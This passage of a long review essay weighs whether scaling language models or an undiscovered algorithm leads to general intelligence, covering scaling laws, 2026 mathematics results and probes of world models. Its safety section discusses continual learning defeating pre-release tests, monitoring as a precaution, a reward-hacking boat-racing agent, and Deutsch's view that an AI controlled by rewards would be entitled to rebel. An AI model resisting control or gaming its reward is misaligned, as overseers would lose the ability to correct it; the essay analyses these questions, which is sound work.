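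The same arithmetic shows how reinforcement learning can seem to create a new ability. If a solution takes 20 correct steps and a model gets each one right 10 percent of the time, it will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is in practice never. If training raises that to 95 percent per step, the model will succeed about 36 percent of the time, though it may not have learned any new kind of step.

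Commenters objected that counting bits treats all information alike. The name of a town's famous pastry takes up about as many bits as a good rule for when to abandon a failing strategy, but only the rule matters to general intelligence. They also asked why companies would spend so much on reinforcement learning if it contributed so little. Byrnes agreed that it makes a large practical difference, but replied that AlphaZero built a whole body of knowledge about its games from nothing, whereas language models take theirs from humans and then adjust it. He acknowledged that it was unsettled whether reinforcement learning could take language models far beyond human concepts.

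Byrnes still believes that humans can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models cannot, "not now and not ever". But he said it was tricky to turn this into predictions about what future models will or won't do. In 2025 he had written that people would probably find out quite soon whether language models could reach superintelligence. He had also predicted that they would never found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. That prediction is still a better test of his view than the general appeal to novelty, because people can argue indefinitely about whether a problem was really new.

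### Consequences for AI safety

If the missing algorithm works as Byrnes expects, powerful AI could arrive with almost no warning. He estimates that AI would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years or less, possibly within a single training run. The developers might never release a weaker version. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy first, with world output doubling over four years before it doubled in one. Those four years would give governments time to react and researchers weaker systems to study.

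The commenter who thought language models took years to develop also expects a new method to work first on large clusters of chips. There it could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine it with language models, which would make the change smoother. Byrnes doubts that the combination would help, because a system trained to imitate would learn to repeat what it doesn't understand, whereas a person would ask what it means.

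Many proposals for controlling AI rely on governments being able to find the enormous data centres needed to train the strongest models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Byrnes's system would need one five-hundredth of that. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train one, and he sees little chance of regulators stopping researchers from publishing experiments on small models. He also worries that campaigns against language models help people developing alternatives, who can present their work as the safer option.

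Byrnes's conclusion about data centres doesn't depend on the exact figure. One commenter put a human lifetime of computation at about 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's budget, and estimated that this much computation cost around $200,000 in 2025. Thousands of companies and universities could afford that. But if the first working version of the algorithm needed a large cluster, limits on data centres could still delay its use until researchers made it more efficient. The limits would also slow the development of language models, which are dangerous enough to justify rules even if Byrnes is right about what comes next.

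It is also uncertain how much of today's safety research would apply to a different kind of AI. Byrnes thinks language models are mostly friendly because they learned to imitate people, who are mostly not ruthless. They also reason largely in readable English, which lets developers check some of what they are doing. Reinforcement learning weakens both advantages, since it favours whatever earns the reward. An AI that learned as the brain does would get its abilities from reinforcement learning, and Byrnes expects it to be ruthless unless someone designs its drives very carefully. He studies human social instincts because people also learn from rewards, yet most of them care about others. When Shapira pressed him for a number, he put the chance of disaster at about 90 percent.

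Continual learning would create a further problem for any kind of AI that had it, because developers test a model before release and assume it will stay roughly the same. A system that keeps learning might fail a test of a dangerous skill in March and master the skill by June. Precautions that don't depend on how a system learned, such as restricting its network access and monitoring what it does, should carry over better than evidence that a particular model behaves well.

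Deutsch draws nearly the opposite lesson from his own undiscovered algorithm. He thinks a program that could create explanations would be a person, and that controlling it with rewards would be a form of slavery it would be entitled to rebel against. He would give it full rights and membership of an open society. He dismisses the fear that it would outpace people by running on better hardware, because he expects the same technology to speed up human thought. This reassurance holds only if people get the speedup about as soon as the program does, and nobody yet knows how to move a brain to faster hardware, as engineers can do with a program in an afternoon.

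## Language models: what scale achieved without a body

Deutsch and Byrnes believe that machines need an undiscovered algorithm to reach general intelligence, and language models are the largest test of that belief. Companies have kept the basic method much the same since 2018 while enlarging nearly everything else. GPT-4 took about a million times as much computation to train as OpenAI's first GPT model. These models also have no body. While a model learns to predict text, nothing it does changes what it reads next.

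### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017 and restated its argument in February 2026 in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He holds that clever new methods matter very little and that about seven things matter a lot. These are the amount of computation, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working as the system grows (such as predicting text or earning rewards), and two technical measures, normalisation and conditioning, that keep the numbers inside the network stable. The hypothesis covered robotics and game-playing as well as language, and it doesn't require a body.

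Amodei uses OpenAI's early models to show why breadth of training data matters. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and performed poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. He remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued by doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact task. He sees reinforcement learning broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to a model's score.

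The hypothesis depends on algorithms more than it seems to. People had to find the objectives and the techniques that keep training stable, and Amodei claims that few such ideas are needed and that engineers already have them.

Amodei concedes that the models' low sample efficiency is a puzzle. He suggests that learning to predict text falls between human evolution and human learning, because a network starts with random weights and a brain starts with its regions already connected. In-context learning would then fall between people's long-term and short-term learning. This is a reasonable partial answer, but the genome is too small for evolution to have handed down anything like the detail that a language model takes from its training text. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much as the human genome.

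### Why Sutton rejects language models

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known statement of the case for computation. Sutton described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built human knowledge into their programs, which helped until progress stalled and a more general method that could use far more computation overtook them. In chess that method was deep search, which offended researchers who had tried to capture how grandmasters think. Sutton concluded that researchers should rely on search and learning, because both keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

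Sutton disagrees with the many people who see language models as the best confirmation of this lesson. His essay ends by asking for agents that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", and the internet text used to train language models records what people have discovered. He told Patel in 2025 that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns to predict what will happen. He added that predicting the next word is not a goal in the world, and that the models don't learn from the consequences of their actions once they are in use. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would then be another case of human knowledge helping early and hindering progress later.

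Patel put a version of this objection to Amodei, though he said Sutton might word it differently. The objection was that if a system had the core of human learning, companies wouldn't need to build special practice environments to teach it Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that the aim is to make training broad enough for the model to generalise, as happened with text, and that nobody is trying to cover every skill.

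Sutton's criticisms apply best to the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes a program or a proof has a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. The remaining dispute is about whether starting from human text limits what comes later. The game of Go provides evidence for Sutton's view. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and a successor trained without human games beat that version by 100 games to none. But Go has exact rules that are easy to simulate, so a program can easily play millions of games against itself. Most of the world has no comparable simulator, and text may be the only practical way to start.

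### What a larger network gains

The scaling law that researchers cite most often comes from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models of different sizes. It has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. After each token (a word or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. N is the number of adjustable weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A and α determine how much error comes from the network's limited size and how quickly that error shrinks as the network grows. B and β do the same for data.

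The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results by reading the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and found that the published constants didn't fit them. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

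Hoffmann's team used its results to train a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*. The corrected formula gives its loss as

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658
= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

Now make the network three times as large, which is roughly the step from a chimpanzee's number of neurons to a human's, and leave the data alone. The size term shrinks by a factor of 3^0.3478, or 1.465, and the loss becomes

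L = 1.8172 + 0.0556 + 0.0752 = 1.9480.

The loss falls by 0.026, or 1.3 percent. The typical probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from 13.9 to 14.3 percent. The original constants give almost the same fall, so this result doesn't depend on the correction.

Tripling a brain could have had a large effect despite the small fall in loss, because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. A fall of 0.026 could mean that the model gives every correct token a probability 2.6 percent higher than before. The formula cannot distinguish this from a case in which 99 tokens in every hundred stay the same and the hundredth goes from a probability of 5 percent to 67 percent. If that token is the answer to a calculation, a model that usually got it wrong now usually gets it right.

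GPT-3 shows how large the difference can be. OpenAI reported in 2020 that the full model, with 175 billion weights, added three-digit numbers correctly 80 percent of the time, while a version with 13 billion did so less than 10 percent of the time. Both had trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula above predicts that the loss fell by about 4 percent between them, though this is a rough estimate because the constants come from another family of models. Some of the sudden improvement comes from marking each answer as either right or wrong. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that models improve more smoothly if each digit earns partial credit. But a sum with some wrong digits is not much use, so all-or-nothing marking is often appropriate.

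The comparison with apes has a further weakness. A brain has far more adjustable connections than a language model and far less data. Suppose a learner has 100 trillion weights, about the number of synapses in a human brain, and hears 100 million words while growing up. The formula gives 0.0065 for the size term and about 2.5 for the data term. Tripling the network would lower the loss by only 0.002, while tripling the data would lower it by about 0.8. Taken literally, this supports Henrich's and Hanson's view that humans gained most from culture, which gave each person more to learn from. However, both the network size and the amount of data are far outside the range of the experiments. The results that Besiroglu and colleagues could not fit came from networks that, like the brain, were large and had very little data.

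The formula is only an approximation, even within its range, though *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the method behind it as widely used. *Skaling* (2026) tested a variant in which the effects of size and data depend on each other. On one large set of training runs, the variant cut the error in predicting larger networks' results by about two thirds.

### Where the algorithm mattered

Before 2017, most of the best language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size memory. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token in its input and can look back at any of them directly. If a novel names a dog in chapter one and the dog reappears in chapter nine, an LSTM must carry the name through all the text in between, while a transformer can look it up if chapter one is still in its input. Engineers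 train both by gradient descent, so the change was in the network's built-in structure, not the learning algorithm.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, measured how much computation was saved by replacing LSTMs with transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the scale of the largest training runs of 2017, the ratio was about 77. The benefit of other choices depended less on scale. For example, Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, helped about as much at every scale the team tested.

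This affects estimates of how much algorithms have improved. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues used more than 200 published results to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months since 2012. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this amounts to about a 22,000-fold improvement over eleven years. But when they tested the main innovations in small models and added estimates for the rest from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold improvement. Including gains that grow with scale raised this to 6,930-fold, and the move from LSTMs to transformers accounted for most of that. So a factor of about 70 appeared only in large training runs. Ho's team also found that increases in computation had contributed even more to performance than better algorithms had.

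These measurements make it hard to treat scale and algorithm as rival explanations, because the transformer helped little on a small computer but enormously in a data centre. The same could be true of brains. Yudkowsky argued that better wiring had made additional brain tissue worth growing, and a design that uses extra neurons well would barely help a small animal.

The transformer is also a problem for Amodei's claim that cleverness matters little. He could count it among the technical measures that let computation flow smoothly through a network. But if that category includes the transformer, it can include almost any future discovery, and the hypothesis would be hard to refute.

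The history also fits poorly with Byrnes's expectation that the missing algorithm will prove itself on a modest amount of computation, since the most valuable recent change in network design needed a large amount to do so. But it helps answer Christiano's point that companies would already have found a powerful new idea. If an idea works well only at large scale, researchers may test it on small models, see a minor improvement and drop it.

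### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the clearest recent evidence of what language models can do. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem posed by Paul Erdős. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September.

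On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers at once. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fell into 372 groups and that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. That is about one group of results for every eleven problems, a high rate for questions that mathematicians had left open. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version sold to the public.

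Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex numbers s. It states that, apart from a simple series of known exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is one half. This implies that the number of primes below x differs from a simple estimate by at most roughly the square root of x.

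The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

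*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Alpöge that gives some idea of who did what. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary argument for a version of the hypothesis about curves instead of whole numbers. His argument uses functions that reach zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. There they considered chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a length for the chain that Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that Claude far outpaced him near the end. His timeline covers six weeks, starting with one of OpenAI's results from 6 October.

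In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, calls the result amazing but warns against reading too much into it. He argues that AI could not have found the proof alone, because a brilliant mathematician steered it. He adds that Claude relied on Lean and on a library that people had spent years building, and that biology and business have nothing similar. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but didn't lead to much else.

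Marcus is right about the guidance. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also judged that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to need the expertise of the person directing it. The October papers are better evidence of what a model can do alone, since nobody was steering it toward most of those results. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker. Deep Blue could list the legal moves in any position and search through millions of them, while an open problem in mathematics doesn't come with a list of useful concepts to try. Terence Tao said in March that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas, and if he was right, Alpöge and Claude found one or the other.

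Forecasters were badly wrong about the timing. As recently as July, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s, and until the week of the announcement they still put it around 2035. Tao had suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The early proof is evidence against the view that language models lack some ingredient of mathematical creativity, because that view gave good reason to expect a long wait.

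It is less certain whether the proof explains anything. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person". Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a guide in ordinary mathematical language. Two days after the announcement, the guide was 265 pages long and its central step still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove, although the Lean code proves the whole theorem. Deutsch might object that a proof nobody can follow is not yet an explanation. But mathematicians often prove a theorem long before anyone can explain clearly why it is true, and a shortened proof appeared within five days.

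### What the proofs imply about bodies and algorithms

A system with no body can now do mathematics at the highest level, which is strong evidence against the view that abstract thought requires a body. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build even advanced mathematics from bodily experience, for example by imagining numbers as places along a path. That may be how humans developed mathematics, but a language model can learn the results from their writing without repeating the experience.

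During reinforcement learning, a model's actions change what it receives next, as they would if it had a body. It can run a program, read the error message and try again, or submit a proof to a checker that rejects a faulty step. The results therefore show that a learner doesn't need limbs and senses, but they don't show that it can learn without trial and error. They also come from a field where everything relevant can be written down. The same kind of model is still very uneven at controlling robots, and Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

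The evidence about algorithms is more mixed. The results rule out the claim that a language model can only rearrange what people already know. They don't show that scale alone was enough, because these systems combine transformers, gradient descent, reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and, for many results, an automatic proof checker. Nobody has shown that a very large LSTM trained only to predict text could have done the same, and the growing gap between LSTMs and transformers suggests that it would have needed an impractical amount of compute.

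The proofs of 2026 also do not show that the models learn efficiently. A model that has read most of published mathematics starts with knowledge that no mathematician has time to acquire, and a human may still learn far more from each page. An algorithm that the models lack could still explain how people learn from little material, or work where nobody can check the answer.

Amodei told Patel he was 90 percent confident that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". His remaining doubts were partly about wars and business failures, and partly about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He said that models already apply much of what they learn from checkable tasks to other kinds of task, and that he was almost certain this would continue. If he is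 wrong about this, the gap between models' performance in mathematics and in work that is hard to check should widen as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

### Companies betting on other methods

Several well-known researchers have left large AI companies to pursue different methods. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes their plans and their differing views of what language models lack.

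Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is what the models learn to predict. A system that predicts every pixel of a video wastes computation on details such as the movement of individual leaves. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into an abstract summary and then predicts the next summary. He wants to combine this with a component that acts, learns from the results and plans by predicting what its actions will do. A robot using one version moved unfamiliar objects on command. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over a billion dollars and has no plans yet for revenue.

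World Labs, founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, raised a billion dollars to build models of three-dimensional environments. Current systems can produce a convincing street scene, but the company admits that they are better at capturing how a place would look than what is actually there, so a simulated city may become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. Oliver Cameron, who runs a similar company, Odyssey, compares today's world models to GPT-2. These models need much more data, and the most useful kind, video of ordinary tasks from a person's point of view, is scarce. Companies now pay people to film themselves doing laundry with cameras strapped to their heads. World models don't use text as their main source of data, but they need scale as much as language models do.

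David Silver, who studied under Sutton and led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, objects to any learning from human data. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over a billion dollars in April 2026 to build systems that learn only from their own experience. AlphaZero is a good precedent for games, but elsewhere it is hard to choose a reward that captures what people want. In an early OpenAI experiment, a program trained to race boats learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race, because circling scored higher. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, thinks the world may have "dodged a bullet" because companies first built AI that learned from human writing.

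Yuan Cao, also formerly of DeepMind, claims most directly that language models cannot have new ideas. He compares a model to a net that engineers can weave ever more densely without closing all the holes. He argues that a model can only recombine what it has stored because its weights are fixed after training. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million to combine language models with symbolic AI, which works with explicit concepts and rules. The combined system is meant to keep adding concepts after training.

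Cao's argument would rule out too much, because fixed rules don't by themselves prevent new results. A few fixed axioms generate endlessly many theorems, and the October papers came from a model whose stored knowledge did not include the answers. His company's demonstration is no more persuasive. Its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet based on a butterfly's wing, but Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, produced something similar when Transformer gave it the same task. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

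The strongest reason for these bets is still sample efficiency. The Transformer article's writer qualified for a driving test in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the writer had already spent years learning how objects and people move, and Waymo's cars kept adding miles long after they had learned to drive. Even so, a gap of more than 100,000 times leaves plenty of room for a better algorithm.

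The people who did most to prove the value of scale are divided over whether it is enough. Ilya Sutskever, whose 2012 image-recognition network started the current boom, thinks that the age of scaling ended around 2025 and that the field has returned to an "age of research", now with very large computers. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sees a roughly 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to look for new architectures, and continues to enlarge its existing models.

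## What networks trained to predict come to represent

Supporters of scale argue that a network cannot predict its data well without building a world model. LeCun and others who have left large AI companies doubt that predicting text produces a good one. Success at mathematics can't settle this, because a right answer could come from a world model or from a large collection of rules of thumb that work in familiar cases but don't form a coherent model. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on fully known worlds, such as a board game or a street map, and checked what the networks learned.

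Some of the disagreement comes from loose use of the term "world model". According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply it to learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system, and even a rule for choosing actions can contain a model implicitly. Some experiments test only whether a network represents the current state, such as the position of every game piece, and not whether it represents how that state changes.

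### Probes and interventions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activity. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately to read a particular fact from those numbers. To test whether a network represents the colour of a disc on a game board, they record the network's activity in thousands of positions, label each recording with the disc's colour, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe also identifies the colour correctly in the remaining positions, the activity contains that information.

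The simplest probes are linear: they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. A more powerful probe can find more, but it might also work out the answer itself from raw inputs that the network only passes along. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network, whose random weights also pass along some information. If the probe does much better on the trained network, that shows training added something.

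The network may not use the information a probe finds. A mechanic can estimate a car's speed from the noise of its tyres, but muffling the noise wouldn't slow the car. Intervening gives stronger evidence because it tests for cause and effect. Researchers edit the activity partway through the calculation so that it encodes a different fact, then check whether the output changes to match. Neuroscientists did something similar with blind Braille readers, first scanning the visual cortex and then disrupting it.

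### An Othello board from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can recolour discs placed much earlier, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which moves are legal now.

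Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only a symbol for each square played, with nothing to indicate that D5 is next to D6, that discs have colours or that there is a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memory of particular games can't explain this, because when the team removed every game with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data, the error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02 percent.

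The team then tested whether the network's activations encoded the board. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Two-layer probes got 1.7 percent wrong, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network.

For the intervention, the team changed the colour of one disc on the internal board by adjusting the network's activity until the probe's output changed to the new colour. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network could not have copied those answers from its training games.

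Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board was stored more simply than this suggested. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to detect black and white, while the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This is efficient because the same rules then work for both players. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6 percent accurate. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer was enough to change a disc's owner, and cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

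The network also seems to use shortcuts. From about the middle of a game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game, most remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, with only 0.11 errors on average. The network apparently had both a world model and shortcuts, so finding one does not rule out the other.

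The network tracks the whole board, which is surprising because many discs have no effect on which move comes next. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces how training produces such features. One possible reason is pre-caching, in which a network computes something early for use in a later prediction.

### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on routes through a Manhattan street map with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a start, a destination and a series of turns written as compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks to the destination. Both gave good directions between new pairs of places, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97 percent of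 the time.

The ability to make legal moves in a game is, on its own, weak evidence that a network has a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four whose seven columns each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random doesn't keep track of the board, but almost all of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

The team therefore used two stricter tests. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different places, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. The team also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns. Finally, it drew the map implied by the random-walk network's own routes. The map had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over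 other streets. A map drawn from real routes with mistakes added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional mistakes did not seem to explain the failure.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the random-walk network. They could reliably read 99.6 percent of intersections from its activity. They then changed the position represented in the network to a different intersection, one turn from the destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the network chose the correct turn from the new position in more than half of the trials. They also found a representation of the destination's direction. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

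The odd streets appeared because the network sometimes mixed up intersections. It has to encode thousands of them in 1,600 numbers, so the codes overlap. On long trips, the signal for the current intersection weakens when the destination is still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. The code for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that would be legal there. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. The repair was only partial, since the score for recognising that two routes had reached the same place rose only from 0.52 to 0.69.

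This reply works only for the random-walk network. The last row of the table comes from Beckmann and colleagues, and the other rows come from Vafa and colleagues.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced at random | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced at random | 0% | 74% |
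| Score for treating the same place alike | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of correct distinctions found between different places | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Intersections that researchers can read reliably | 12.7% | 99.6% |

Without detours, the two networks look equally competent. But the first was trained only on routes from drivers who never made a wrong turn, so it had no examples of how to recover from one. It also had less data, 2.9 million routes compared with 91 million. This difference is probably not the main reason it handled detours worse, because a third network trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes did about as badly.

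Othello gives a similar result. Li's team trained one network on random games and another on about 112,000 games from human tournaments. When Vafa and colleagues forced unexpected moves, the tournament network failed immediately, while the random-game network kept playing almost perfectly. The rules are hard to learn from expert games because experts avoid most legal moves, though the random-game network again had far more games to learn from.

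Making the network larger did not solve the problem either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi experiment and found that adding layers helped a lot but widening them hardly helped. In Beckmann's comparison, a narrow network with about 88 million weights completed 77.5 percent of rides with detours, while the original random-walk network, with 1.5 billion weights, completed 63.1 percent.

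Random walks resemble what a learner experiences when it explores, which is an argument for embodied training. But the taxi networks learned from recorded walks and never chose where to go during training, so varied experience may matter more than acting.

### Orbits without gravitation

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also governs tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would make the same step from prediction to explanation. They trained it on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

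They then used what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the network's activity. Instead, researchers train the network a little further on a new task with few examples and examine how it generalises. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples of the force on a planet to predict the rest. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

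where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The network's predictions of the force were poor. The team used a program to search for the formula that best fit those predictions, and got a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

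However, a network could predict the simulated orbits perfectly by continuing ellipses, without learning about forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a simple ellipse around its sun.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed how to get a transformer to learn the force. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and a network can't calculate a force from distance if its distances are wrong. Liu's team used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the training inputs so the network would learn to cope with its own small errors.

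With those changes, a network that saw 100 past positions learned Kepler's description. Linear probes could read the shape of the ellipse from its activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the team let the network see just the last two positions, the results reversed, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999. An approximation to Newton's law of motion shows why two positions are enough:

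r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)(Δt)².

Here r is the planet's position, Δt is the time between observations and a is the acceleration caused by the sun's pull. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term bends it toward the sun. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse directly, so a network given only those has to compute the pull.

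The restriction therefore mattered more than additional data or computation. But Liu's team chose two positions because it already knew Newton's law, and a scientist studying an unknown force would not have that hint. The evidence that the network represents the force also comes only from probes, because the team did not edit that representation and check whether the predicted orbit changed.

The network that learned ellipses also predicted orbits more accurately than the one that learned forces, which is a serious problem for the argument that better prediction always leads to a deeper world model. Training a network to predict favors whatever works best on the data, and for single planets that was geometry. Supporters of scale can reply that the data were too narrow, and that ellipses would not have been enough if the network had also been trained on comets, falling apples and planets that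 disturb one another. That is reasonable, but neither team tested it.

### A theorem about general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can reach many different goals must contain a model of the world, however it learned to reach them. This result counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because an agent can look at the world itself.

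They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals with up to n steps in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and some goals offer a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who observes only its choices can then estimate every P with an error of at most

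√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

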